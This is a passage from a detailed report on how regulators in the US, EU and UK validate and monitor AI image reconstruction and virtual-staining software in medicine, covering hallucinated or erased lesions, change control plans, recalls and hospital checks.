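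A hospital laboratory that trained its own staining network and used it only for its own patients could argue that the ruling protects it. That argument is untested. The case was about laboratory tests in general, and the law treats some software as a device. The ruling does not protect a company that sells virtual-staining software for diagnosis. A laboratory that buys a research-use product and makes diagnoses from it becomes responsible for validating it.

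Laboratories still have to comply with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA), which require certification, qualified staff and regular inspections. Before reporting results from a test that the FDA has not authorised, a laboratory must establish its accuracy, precision, sensitivity, specificity and range. CLIA does not require evidence that the result is clinically useful. New York State also reviews many such tests before laboratories may use them.

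CLIA also requires laboratories to check an IHC stain, each time they use it, on tissue that should react and tissue that should not. The check works because the same chemicals touch the control and the patient's tissue, so a bad batch of antibody shows up on both. A laboratory could run its network on a control slide every day, but a correct result would be weak evidence that the network will work for the next patient, whose tissue may be unlike anything in the training data.

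#### Validating a slide scanner

The College of American Pathologists' *Validating Whole Slide Imaging Systems for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology* (2021) is the main professional guideline for laboratories starting to diagnose from a screen. It calls for at least 60 cases for each use, such as H&E slides of fixed tissue, and another 20 for an additional use such as IHC. The same pathologist reads each case on glass and on screen, at least two weeks apart. If the two diagnoses agree in fewer than 95% of cases, the laboratory should find the cause and try to fix it.

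Sixty cases are enough to catch a badly configured scanner but too few to measure the true rate of agreement precisely. If 57 of 60 cases agree (95%), the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from 1% to 14%. If a network invented or erased an important feature in one case in 50, there would be a 30% chance that none of the 60 cases showed the error. The College wrote the guideline for scanners that photograph real stains, and a laboratory that followed it for a virtual stain would learn too little about rare hallucinations.

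#### In-house tests in the European Union

Article 5(5) of the EU's 2017 In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation allows health institutions to make and use their own diagnostic tests without a CE mark. The institution must have a suitable quality system, document the test, publish a declaration about it and review experience from its use. It may not transfer the test to another legal entity or produce it on an industrial scale. From 31 December 2030 it must also justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. A university hospital could use its own virtual stain under these conditions, but would probably have to reconsider using it once a company sold a CE-marked one. A commercial stain for diagnosing cancer would normally need review by a notified body.

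### Staining the same tissue afterwards

Developers of virtual stains can often obtain a reference image that developers of CT software cannot. They photograph an unstained section, compute the virtual stain, then stain the same section chemically and photograph it again. A pathologist can then compare the virtual and chemical stains of the same cells to look for missing or false nuclei. In radiology, a similar check would require the patient to return for a second scan or have a biopsy, which samples only a small part of the organ.

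The method works less well when a network turns H&E into IHC, because the section already has dye on it. Laboratories often apply the antibody to the next slice instead. *Topology-aware Pathological Consistency Matching for Weakly-Paired IHC Virtual Staining* (2026) warns that misalignment between adjacent sections can mislead a network in training. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable. If nuclei are balls of diameter d and sections have thickness t, the share of nuclei in one section that also appear in the next is

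d ÷ (d + t)

If nuclei are 8 micrometres across and sections are 4 micrometres thick, two-thirds of the nuclei in the H&E image also appear in the adjacent section used as the reference. For the other third, even a perfect virtual stain would seem to show nuclei that don't exist. Washing out the H&E dyes and staining the same section again avoids this, but can damage the tissue or weaken the staining reaction.

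The chemical stain is also an imperfect standard, because its colour and strength vary between laboratories and technicians. A laboratory that buys a virtual stain to save tissue will not also stain every section chemically, so the reference is missing in routine use.

Re-staining can reveal an error but cannot add information that the original image lacked. Granstedt and colleagues advise against generative models where the input and output depend on very different physics, such as when computing a CT scan from a PET scan. HER2 protein is not visible on an H&E slide, so a network has to infer it from the cell shapes and arrangements that usually accompany it. Patients whose tumours look typical but have an unusual HER2 status are at greatest risk.

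### Evaluations of virtual stains

The most relevant experiments compare diagnoses made from virtual and chemical stains. Aydogan Ozcan's group at UCLA, which has done much of the work on virtual staining, ran one on biopsies from transplanted organs. Four pathologists looked for signs of rejection without knowing which images were virtual. UCLA reported that their diagnoses from the two kinds of stain agreed in 82.4% of lung biopsies and 91.7% of heart biopsies.

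Both figures are below the College's 95% target for slide scanners. However, grading rejection is harder than making many diagnoses, and pathologists may disagree with their own earlier readings of the same glass slide. Measuring that disagreement, as the Philips trial did, would show how much more the virtual stain adds. The direction of the errors also matters, because a missed rejection can cost the patient the organ, while a false diagnosis of rejection leads to unnecessary treatment.

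Other studies test whether experts can tell virtual stains from chemical ones. *Label-Free Whole Slide Virtual Multi-Staining Using Dual-Excitation Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Microscopy* (2025) describes stains computed from the way unstained tissue absorbs light. In 30 judgements of the virtual images, pathologists answered "chemical" 18 times and "virtual" once, and were uncertain 11 times. Their judgements of chemically stained images were almost the same (17, one and 12). The virtual images scored an average of 2.67 out of 3 for diagnostic quality.

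Immunologists at Cancer Research Malaysia also could not consistently tell real HER2 stains from those generated by *HistDiT* (2026), a diffusion model that turns H&E images into HER2 stains. The developers left HER2 scoring by pathologists for later work. Pictor Labs reports that pathologists found its computer-generated stains visually comparable to chemical ones in 99–100% of the regions they reviewed.

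These results show that the images are realistic, which is necessary for a usable product. They are poor evidence of safety, because a network that replaced a patient's tissue with a realistic image of someone else's would pass the same test.

A better questionnaire covers specific mistakes. In *Deep learning-enabled virtual multiplexed immunostaining of label-free tissue for vascular invasion assessment* (2025), a network computed three stains of thyroid tissue to help pathologists see whether a tumour had entered blood vessels. The evaluation covered whether the virtual stain marked the cells that line the vessels and whether it marked other cells by mistake. The second question identifies false features, which a general quality score would miss.

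In another useful design, *Semi-Supervised Virtual Staining via Morphology Preservation and Histopathological Realism Constraints* (2026) compares four-class HER2 scoring from virtual stains with scoring from the original H&E images, as a lower reference point, and from real IHC, as an upper one. The paper's method gave the best results among the virtual stains. Because the network cannot add information about the patient, the comparison with H&E shows whether it has made the existing information easier to use.

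#### A test on another laboratory's tissue

Virtual stains can fail badly on unfamiliar data. *spora* (2026), a dataset and testing platform for maps of proteins in tissue, tests three published models on tissue data that Hickey and colleagues released in 2023. The table gives the results for CD3, which marks T cells, and CD31, which marks the lining of blood vessels. A correlation of 1 would mean the predicted protein levels rise and fall exactly with the real ones.

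| Protein | Model | Correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD3 | GigaTIME | 0.072 | 0.395 |
| CD3 | HistoPlexer | 0.007 | 0.624 |
| CD3 | ROSIE | 0.042 | 0.123 |
| CD31 | HistoPlexer | 0.013 | 0.722 |
| CD31 | ROSIE | 0.074 | 0.040 |

The correlations are close to zero, so the models' predictions gave almost no information about where the proteins were. HistoPlexer has the lowest correlation and the highest SSIM for both proteins. Its SSIM is probably high because most of each image contains none of the protein, so a nearly blank prediction matches the real image almost everywhere. A developer who compared the models only by SSIM would have chosen the worst one for finding T cells.

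The test is harsh, because slight misalignment lowers the correlation and the models may do much better on tissue like their training data. But a hospital's tissue will also differ from the developer's. *Pathology-Guided Virtual Staining Metric for Evaluation and Training* (2025) similarly says that ordinary image scores often fail to measure the diagnostic quality of virtual stains, and proposes a score that uses knowledge of tissue.

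### Detecting hallucinations automatically

Ozcan's group has built a program, AQuA, that looks for faulty virtual stains without a chemical reference. They describe it in *Autonomous Quality and Hallucination Assessment for Virtual Tissue Staining and Digital Pathology* (2024). The program starts from a microscope image of unstained tissue and works in repeated cycles:

1. The staining network computes a virtual stain from the unstained image.
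2. A second network turns the virtual stain back into an unstained image.
3. The program repeats both steps several times, keeping each result.
4. A classifier, trained on good and faulty examples, examines how the images change from cycle to cycle and accepts or rejects the stain.

If the staining network has invented tissue, the reverse network tends to produce something unlike the original, and the discrepancy gives the error away.

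AQuA classified images of kidney tissue with 99.8% accuracy and lung tissue with 97.8%. Pathologists who saw only the stained images accepted some realistic errors, such as missing nuclei, that AQuA rejected. According to UCLA's *AI Watching AI* (2025), AQuA also caught faults in chemically stained slides and types of hallucination that were not in its training data. UCLA has applied for a patent that names Ozcan and two other team members as inventors.

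The main weakness is that the team made the faulty test stains with deliberately under-trained networks. A finished product would make fewer and subtler errors, and a detector that recognises poorly trained networks may not notice when a well-trained one leaves out a single cluster of tumour cells. As in unpaired training, faint traces of a deleted feature could also hide the error from the detector.

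Even a very accurate detector would raise many false alarms on whole slides. A piece of tissue 15 mm square, scanned at 0.25 micrometres per pixel, fills about 860 fields of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels. If the detector wrongly rejected 0.2% of good fields, it would raise nearly two false alarms per slide, and at 2.2% it would raise about 19. If the staining network hallucinated in one field in 1,000, only about a third of the alarms would be real, even at the lower false-alarm rate.

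That could still be useful, because a laboratory that had kept the unstained section could stain it chemically for the pathologist whenever the program raised an alarm. It would save tissue in the other cases.

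## Duties after sale and changes to authorised software

If reconstruction software loses small lesions from a faster or lower-dose scan, hospital staff may never find out, because they have no fuller scan to compare it with, whereas a laboratory that has kept an unstained section can go back and check. Most of the duties that apply after sale begin only when someone notices a problem. The United States relies most on people noticing problems, while the EU and Great Britain also require manufacturers to look for them.

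### Reports, corrections and recalls in the United States

A manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days about any information that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The deadline shortens to five working days if the problem calls for urgent action to protect the public. Hospitals and outpatient imaging centres must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days. They don't have to report malfunctions that harm no one.

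These rules work better for a scanner that burns a patient than for software that hides a tumour. A late cancer diagnosis can count as a serious injury, but someone has to connect it with the software. Radiologists also miss small lesions on conventional scans, so a hospital that reviews the case will probably blame the radiologist or the size of the lesion.

It can also be unclear whether an omitted lesion legally counts as a malfunction. A device malfunctions if it fails to perform as intended or to meet its performance specifications, which include the claims on its label. If the label claims only that the software produces images of the body, the manufacturer could argue that an image that omits a 5 mm metastasis is within specification. The FDA could reply, more convincingly, that the images are meant for diagnosis. A label that stated the smallest lesion the software preserves would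 leave much less room for dispute.

A manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must report this to the FDA within 10 working days. A software patch counts as a correction, so a recall may not require removing any scanners. The FDA then classifies the recall by severity. Class I recalls are the most serious, although Class I devices are those with the lowest risk. Most recalls are voluntary, but the agency can order one if a device would probably cause serious harm or death.

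FDA guidance treats a software change that improves a sound product as an enhancement rather than a recall, and the company need not report it. A company that discovers its network blurs small lesions and fixes the fault must report the fix. But if the company retrains the network for sharper images and unknowingly corrects the same fault, it need not report the change, so nobody tells hospitals that their earlier scans should be reviewed.

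### Quality systems and ordered surveillance

Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality rule has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for how device companies manage design, production and complaints. The agency's 2024 guidance on planned software changes, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, describes the old and new requirements as substantially similar overall. Manufacturers must gather feedback after sale, investigate complaints, correct the causes of faults and test design changes before release.

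The rule applies to every maker of reconstruction software, but the FDA generally checks compliance through inspections rather than when reviewing a 510(k) application. The rule also has a gap for learned software. Lenz points out that a design change triggers new testing, but performance can drift even when the design stays the same. For example, if a hospital switches to a faster scanning protocol, the network receives different data even though the manufacturer has changed nothing.

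The FDA can fill such a gap for a particular product by ordering the manufacturer to carry out surveillance. Delfino and colleagues explain that it may do this for a class II device if, among other grounds, a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Heavy use in children also qualifies. The manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan, and the surveillance normally lasts up to three years. A CT network that erased liver metastases from its images could plausibly meet the first condition, but FDA officials would need some reason to suspect the problem.

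| US duty | What triggers it | Automatic or exceptional |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | The manufacturer or hospital learns of possible harm | Automatic |
| Reports of corrections and removals | The manufacturer acts to reduce a risk to health | Automatic |
| Complaint handling and corrective action | A complaint or the company's own findings | Automatic |
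| Surveillance study | An FDA order | Exceptional |
| Performance-monitoring plan | A rule for that device type, a condition of approval or the company's choice | Exceptional for 510(k) devices |

510(k) clearance does not routinely require a manufacturer to track how well its software performs. In its January 2025 draft guidance, the FDA advises every maker of an AI device to have a monitoring plan, but says it generally does not require one in a 510(k) application unless the regulation for that type of device does. The regulations for CT, MRI and PET scanners do not require one.

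The draft suggests that a plan cover changes in patients, disease prevalence, users and input data, along with methods for assessing performance, releasing updates and telling users about the results. Tracking inputs is practical for a reconstruction network, because software can record the dose, body size and protocol of each scan and warn when they move outside the range of the training data. Such a warning would have been useful for the heavy patients in whom Canon's AiCE failed. Tracking performance is much harder, because the hospital seldom has a reference image.

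### Predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and retraining a reconstruction network often could. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. The FDA issued guidance on what a plan should contain in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025, as reported by Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

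A plan has three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** This lists the specific changes and the performance the device should have after each one. The FDA recommends a "limited number" of changes, according to the FDA Law Blog (2025).
- **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the company will manage data, retrain the model, test the result against limits fixed beforehand and release the update.
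- **Impact assessment.** This weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will control the risks.

A predetermined change control plan best suits specific changes that the company can test without raising new clinical questions, such as support for another scanner model or retraining on more scans of the same kind. Minor changes that never needed a new 510(k) don't belong in a plan, and the company only documents them. The FDA Group, a consultancy that is not part of the FDA, lists three kinds of change that do not fit, based on a 2024 FDA draft covering all devices: fixes for safety problems or recalls, new patient populations, and changes that may need new clinical data.

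The limits are less firm in practice. AiMIFY's authorised plan includes retraining for infants and children, who seem very much like a new patient population. The AI guidance is separate from the 2024 draft, and the FDA's reviewers may have accepted AiMIFY's test methods as adequate for children. The plan is not public, so a hospital cannot tell why the FDA allowed this retraining.

Under section 515C, another company that uses the device as its predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA originally cleared, before any changes under the plan. Unreviewed updates therefore cannot become the standard for the next clearance. The drawback is that if an update makes small lesions easier to see, competitors still only have to match the older version.

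The plan can cover software that updates itself. This would be risky for image reconstruction, because a network that kept learning from a hospital's routine scans would do so without reference images. Retraining by the company, with a test before each release, is much easier to justify.

### Worked example: a new head coil

Suppose a company sells a network that reconstructs brain MRI from a quarter of the usual data, and the FDA has cleared it for a head coil with 20 receiving elements. The scanner's manufacturer is about to launch a coil with 64. Each element mostly picks up signal from nearby tissue, so the new coil changes how noise varies across the brain. A network trained on the old noise pattern might smooth away real detail in one place and leave noise that resembles detail in another. The new coil needs its own clearance, but the software company anticipated it and included retraining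 the network in its plan.

The description of modifications is limited to one named coil, adults, the same magnet strength, at most fourfold acceleration and the same indications for use.

For the test, the company collects full scans of 300 adults, made with the new coil at four hospitals that supplied no training data. Engineers add one lesion, 3 to 5 mm across, to the raw data of each scan. They choose lesions that radiologists reliably find when all the data are available. They then discard three-quarters of the data and run the network on the rest. Three radiologists, who do not know how each image was made, mark any lesions. A lesion counts as lost if at least two of them miss it. The company locks the test cases away before retraining begins.

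| Test | Limit fixed in the plan |
|---|---|
| Small lesions lost | At most 3 of 300 |
| Scans without an added lesion in which the network creates a false one | At most 3 of 300 |
| Sharpness and noise in a phantom | Within 10% of the cleared version |
| Scans with the old coil | All the original tests passed again |

The fourth test protects existing customers, because a network retrained for both coils could get worse on the old one.

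If the network loses three of the 300 lesions, the most the limit allows, its true rate of loss is below about 2.6% with 95% confidence. A network that truly lost 3% of such lesions would have only a 2% chance of passing. One that lost 0.5% would pass 93% of the time, and one that lost 1% would pass 65% of the time, so a company that expected a rate near 1% would need more cases.

If the network passes, the company updates the label and version number, tells its customers and releases the new version without asking the FDA. If the network fails, the company may not relax the limit. It can retrain the network and try again, but it should use fresh test cases. If the company made ten versions that each lost 3% of lesions, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 18%. Developers also learn from failed tests, so a reused test set gradually becomes training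 data.

The company would need a new 510(k) for related changes such as eightfold acceleration, use in children, support for another manufacturer's scanner, or a claim that the software helps find metastases. It would also need one to sell a version that fails to meet one of the limits.

The plan's value depends on the limits it sets. If the company had written that average SSIM must stay above 0.95, the FDA could have authorised a plan that allowed each retrained version to lose more strokes from its images than the last.

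### The 2025 request for comment and what followed

In autumn 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) covered six subjects: measures of performance, methods of evaluation, sources of data, triggers for closer investigation, how people use the devices, and practical barriers. The agency acknowledged that companies test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how a device will behave as patients and clinical practice change. The document proposed no policy, and comments closed on 1 December 2025.

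The American Hospital Association told the FDA that monitoring should not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive" and that hospitals differ in what they can manage, 24x7 reported. This concern is reasonable because a small hospital cannot run a laboratory to check its scanner software, and a monitoring duty that only large centres could meet would produce data only about their patients.

No binding requirement has followed. The January 2025 guidance is still a draft, although MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, director of the FDA's device centre, told a conference that the centre planned to finalise it. One FDA agenda put the guidance on the B-list, the lower of two priority levels. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is also among the FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027. The August 2026 discussion paper raised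 monitoring again, as a possible exchange for less evidence before sale. Lenz thinks the paper's ideas for controls after sale may need new legal powers.

The most concrete result is an FDA contract with ECRI, a US non-profit that studies patient safety, to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December 2026. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes a nationwide system with 12 months of data, public dashboards and an advisory group of hospitals, which is recruiting until March 2027. In November, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described a more modest framework that hospitals would help to develop, and gave no timetable, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). On either account, useful data are unlikely before 2028.

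### The European Union

The EU's device regulation requires every manufacturer to run a surveillance system that actively collects data on its device throughout the device's life. The manufacturer writes a plan that names its data sources, the indicators it will use to reassess benefits and risks, and its methods for investigating complaints. These duties apply to a stand-alone denoiser as well as to a scanner.

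The plan must include clinical follow-up after sale or a justification for leaving it out. Follow-up means collecting clinical data to confirm that the device is safe and performs as intended, and to find unknown risks. For a CT network, a company could gather scans of patients who also had a liver MRI within a few weeks, then count the small metastases visible on MRI but not on CT. A company that makes modest claims for its software might instead submit the same kind of laboratory evidence as before sale, if its notified body accepts that.

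Manufacturers of class IIa devices and above also write a periodic safety update report, which summarises the surveillance data, the follow-up results, the number of devices sold and any corrective action. They update it at least every year for classes IIb and III and at least every two years for class IIa. The report for a network built into a CT scanner therefore needs an annual update, while the report for a stand-alone MRI denoiser usually needs one every two years.

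Manufacturers must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days of learning of them, within 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and within two days for a serious threat to public health. The definition of a serious incident covers indirect and potential harm, so a diagnosis delayed by a faulty image qualifies. Manufacturers must also report a significant rise in less serious incidents. These duties, like their US equivalents, depend on someone recognising an incident.

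The AI Act will add duties once its high-risk requirements apply to medical devices in August 2028. Providers will have to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy. They can include this in their existing surveillance plans. Hospitals will have to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, tell the provider about risks and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is short for image software, since a missed metastasis may not be found until the next scan a year later.

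For medical devices, the AI Act requires extra incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, and leaves the reporting of harm to health to device law. It also contains a version of the change control plan. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment.

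### The United Kingdom

Great Britain's new surveillance rules took effect on 16 June 2025. They are close to the EU's and cover devices with either a CE or a UKCA mark. Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan, actively collect data and report serious incidents to the MHRA within the same time limits as in the EU (15, 10 or two days). They must also write safety update reports, every year for class IIb and III devices and every two years for class IIa.

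Class I devices need only a simpler surveillance report, updated at least every three years. The maker of a class I denoiser would review its own surveillance data, with no outside body involved unless the MHRA asks. This is weak supervision for software that can remove a lesion from a scan.

### If a network blurred small lesions and nobody complained

Suppose a CT reconstruction network has blurred liver lesions under 5 mm since it went on sale. Radiologists miss some of them, but the images look excellent and no hospital complains.

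| Regime | What might reveal the fault | Would it probably work? |
|---|---|---|
| US reporting and recall rules | A hospital or company connects a late diagnosis with the software | No |
| US quality-system rule | A complaint, or new tests after a design change | Only if the tests include small lesions |
| US ordered surveillance | An FDA order | No, since nothing prompts one |
| US change control plan | Tests on a retrained version | Only if a limit covers small lesions and the company retrains |
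| EU device regulation | Clinical follow-up and periodic reports | Only if the follow-up counts lesions |
| EU AI Act, from 2028 | Checks on accuracy during use | Only if accuracy means more than likeness to a reference image |
| Great Britain | The same surveillance as in the EU | As in the EU, but less likely for class I software |

The EU and British rules have the best chance of catching a reconstruction fault that causes missed lesions, because they require manufacturers to collect data even when nobody has complained. But a company could comply by sending radiologists a questionnaire on image quality, and they would rate the images highly despite the fault. Its safety report could then list a million scans and no incidents, as it would for a faultless product. A notified body could close most of this gap by rejecting any follow-up plan for a reconstruction network unless the plan includes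 a count of missed lesions.

The AI Act's logs would help only afterwards, in tracing the affected patients. In the United States, a hospital might have to trace them from its own records.

Pooled data could reveal the fault without reference images. Suppose the network lowers the share of abdominal scans in which radiologists report small liver lesions from 5% to 4%. Detecting this fall reliably (with 80% power at the 5% significance level) takes about 6,700 scans each from before and after the network was installed. A hospital that does 3,000 such scans a year would need more than two years of data from each period, while twenty such hospitals together would need about six weeks. A change in the mix of patients might also cause the fall, so it would justify comparing the network's images with full-dose scans but would not prove a fault. None of these regimes requires hospitals to pool such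 figures. ECRI's project could pool them if the participating hospitals include reconstruction software among the devices they track.

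## Failures seen in use and monitoring by hospitals

Radiologists in Bern, Switzerland, found that a reconstructed MRI scan showed damage to a man's hip that was probably not there. They noticed only because they had also scanned the joint conventionally during the same appointment.

### The hip with false cartilage damage

*Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* (Bosbach, Merdes and colleagues, 2024) describes an otherwise healthy 30-year-old man with pain in his right hip. He had an MR arthrogram, an MRI scan taken after a doctor injects contrast fluid into the joint to make cartilage damage stand out. An 18 kg weight pulled on his leg to open the joint. The paper compares two versions of the same series of images. The joint was intact on the conventional version, but on the faster one, reconstructed by Siemens's Deep Resolve Boost, cartilage appeared to be lifting off the bone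 (delamination) and there was a diffuse defect on the upper outer part of the ball of the joint.

The false damage appeared in at least 11 consecutive slices, each 2 mm thick. This would have made the error more convincing, since radiologists tend to trust a finding that continues from slice to slice because random noise rarely does. Delfino and colleagues cite the case as a warning and explain that a network's errors can mix the patient's own anatomy with patterns from the training data, which makes them hard to recognise.

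The two scans differed in more than the reconstruction method.

| Setting | Conventional series | Deep Resolve Boost series |
|---|---|---|
| Scan time | 3 min 3 s | 2 min 3 s |
| Times each reading was repeated and averaged | 2 | 1 |
| Acceleration factor | 2 | 3 |
| Pixel size as scanned | 0.44 × 0.63 mm | 0.24 × 0.27 mm |

The faster scan was also set to a much higher resolution, with pixels about a quarter of the area of the conventional ones. MRI signal is proportional to the volume of tissue that produces it, and the signal-to-noise ratio is also proportional to the square root of scan time. If the other scanner settings were similar, the signal-to-noise ratio of the faster scan's raw data was only about a fifth of the conventional scan's. If the hospital had kept the old pixel size and only saved the minute, the ratio would have fallen by less than 20%. The network therefore had to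 compensate for a very weak signal, much weaker than in a department that uses such software only to save time.

Bosbach and colleagues blame the network, but they do not show a conventional reconstruction of the fast scan's data, so they cannot tell whether the network or the scan settings were responsible. They also treat the conventional image as correct, although no surgeon looked inside the joint. *Poor Sensitivity of Magnetic Resonance Arthrography to Detect Hip Chondral Delamination* (2019), a review of 227 patients who had hip surgery, suggests that the conventional scan could in principle have missed real damage that the finer scan showed, but this is unlikely here. Damage extending through about 2 cm of a joint held open by traction should have left some trace on the conventional images. The review also concerned the cartilage of the socket, whereas the suspected defect was on the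 ball.

Surgery provides a firmer check on MRI findings. *Deep learning and conventional hip MRI for the detection of labral* describes 32 patients who had both kinds of MRI before keyhole hip surgery, which let the surgeon inspect the cartilage directly. Comparing the scans with the surgeon's findings can reveal both damage the scans missed and damage they showed falsely. However, all the patients had a hip condition that led to surgery, so the group probably included few healthy joints in which a network could add a false defect.

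Comparison with other images also revealed the temporal-lobe artifacts in Hakim's study and the false liver spots in Akita's. Most of these examples involve something added to an image. They probably underrepresent missing findings, which give nobody a reason to check.

### Recalls of imaging software

GE HealthCare began recalling its Omni Legend PET/CT scanners in December 2025 because a software fault could put streaks across PET images (Iversen, 2026, *GE Healthcare recalls Omni Legend PET systems due to image artifact issue*). The FDA rated the recall Class II, the middle of its three levels of severity. The Dutch health inspectorate, IGJ (2026), published GE's warning to European customers, in which the company says the streaks are intermittent, can mimic disease and could lead to a misdiagnosis if nobody notices them.

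In February 2025, GE sent a correction notice to users of MIM, a program for viewing and combining scans. According to FDA records, MIM could give too high a figure for maximum tracer uptake when it fused two images covering different areas of the body. Doctors use that figure to judge whether a tumour is active or responding to treatment. In August 2021, GE began a recall because its software left slices out of 3D MRI images (FDA, *Class 2 Device Recall Discovery MR750 3.0T*, 2021). The FDA closed that recall in May 2026.

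None of these notices identifies a neural network as the cause. The faults also left signs that a user could notice, such as a streak, a gap in a stack of slices, or a measurement that changed when repeated, whereas a lesion erased from the image would leave no such sign.

### What the recall and incident counts include

Three research teams have counted US recalls of AI-enabled devices of every kind.

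| Analysis | Devices | Recalls | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* | 878 | 162 recalls | Software design caused 68; companies were still investigating 37 |
| Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* | 950 | 182 recall events on 60 devices | 109 for diagnostic or measurement errors |
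| Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* | 903 | 43 devices recalled | 30 of the 43 were radiology devices |

The totals differ partly because the teams counted different things. Lee and colleagues, for example, counted a recall more than once if it covered several devices. The published counts group devices by specialty or by cause, so they do not show how many recalls concerned image reconstruction.

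Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of stand-alone programs. The first group includes networks built into scanners, and the second includes denoisers sold separately. A company may recall a scanner for a faulty table or an overheating part, so the difference doesn't show that built-in networks are more dangerous.

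Missing clinical evidence is a more relevant warning sign. Lee and colleagues estimate that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of devices with one. After adjusting for other differences between the devices, they estimated a smaller effect and could not rule out that there was none. The pattern still matters to hospitals because some denoisers, such as ClariCT.AI, reached the US market without a reported reader study.

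Lee and colleagues counted 182 recall events, of which 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. A hospital that buys a new product should therefore check it most closely in its first months of use.

Reports of harm are a poor guide to which products will have problems. Of the 43 recalled devices that Ren and colleagues studied, 22 had no matching entry in the FDA's adverse-event database or among European safety notices. They matched records by product and company name, so they may have missed some matches. Even so, many of these recalls probably began with something other than a report of harm, such as a company's own tests.

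Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the FDA's adverse-event database for 2010 to 2023. They linked 943 reports to AI devices, of which 594 concerned just two types of product, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter. The categories that could include learned reconstruction or enhancement account for only 47 reports:

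- 19 for MRI systems
- 16 for CT systems
- 11 for image-processing software
- 1 for PET systems

Even 47 is too high a count of reported image errors, because the categories cover whole scanners. Sixteen of the 19 MRI reports describe injuries, and MRI scanners can cause injuries unrelated to the image, such as burns. The reports are also incomplete: none gives the location of the event, and 73% do not state whether a health professional made the report. The database does not record how often hospitals use each product, so nobody can turn these counts into a rate. Delfino and colleagues put the number of radiological examinations in the United States in the hundreds of millions a year, and 47 reports in 14 years are almost no evidence of how often the images from those examinations were wrong.

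### Why an erased lesion rarely becomes a report

Babic and colleagues describe how one missed diagnosis reached the database. In January 2019 a patient had a negative result from a HeartFlow analysis, which uses a CT scan to estimate whether narrowed arteries are restricting blood flow to the heart. The patient later had serious chest pain, another CT scan showed that the result had been wrong, and doctors urgently sent the patient for a heart catheter procedure. HeartFlow filed an injury report, although it traced the error to one of its analysts and not to the software.

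That patient had alarming symptoms, a second test contradicted the first, and a named product had given an explicit answer that proved wrong. When reconstruction software erases a liver metastasis, usually none of this happens. The tumour may grow for months before anyone sees it, and a reviewer is then likely to blame the radiologist or the lesion's size, not the software. By then the hospital has often deleted the raw measurements, so nobody can make a conventional image for comparison.

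The other obstacle is that a single missed lesion doesn't show whether the software caused it. If radiologists miss 5% of lesions on conventional images and 10% on a network's images, half of the misses on the network's images would have happened anyway. Babic and colleagues point out that many AI faults are visible only across a large group of patients, whereas the FDA's system collects incidents one at a time. They propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes in training data, conditions of use and performance. For a reconstruction network, the most useful update would cover the doses and scan speeds that hospitals use, since these determine how much the software has to fill in.

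### Checks a hospital can run

In 2024 the American College of Radiology, the European Society of Radiology and three other societies published joint advice on buying, installing and monitoring AI tools in radiology. Monitoring is simplest for a program that gives an answer, because staff can compare it with the radiologist's report. A reconstruction network produces only an image, which staff can't check this way, so a department has to create its own comparisons.

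**Acceptance testing.** Before clinical use, a medical physicist scans a phantom with every protocol that will use the network and stores the results as a baseline. The 2019 report of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine's Task Group 233 describes suitable CT tests, including ones for methods that treat faint and bright objects differently. Testing also needs to include patients at the edge of what the software can handle, such as very heavy people and those with metal implants. Bosbach and colleagues ask whether a network trained on adults works equally well in children, and a children's hospital should ask the manufacturer the same before using the software on patients.

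The physicist should repeat the phantom tests after every software upgrade. ACR-accredited centres have a physicist test each CT and MRI scanner once a year, but a manufacturer may release several updates between visits, some under a change control plan that allows them without a new FDA review. A hospital can ask for a purchase contract that requires advance notice of updates. Even stable phantom results would be weak evidence of how well the software reconstructs small lesions in patients.

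Keeping a conventional CT image alongside the learned reconstruction adds no radiation, because the scanner can reconstruct both from the same raw data. It requires only extra computing time and storage. The department should send both versions to the archive, as the raw data may not be kept long enough for anyone to go back to them.

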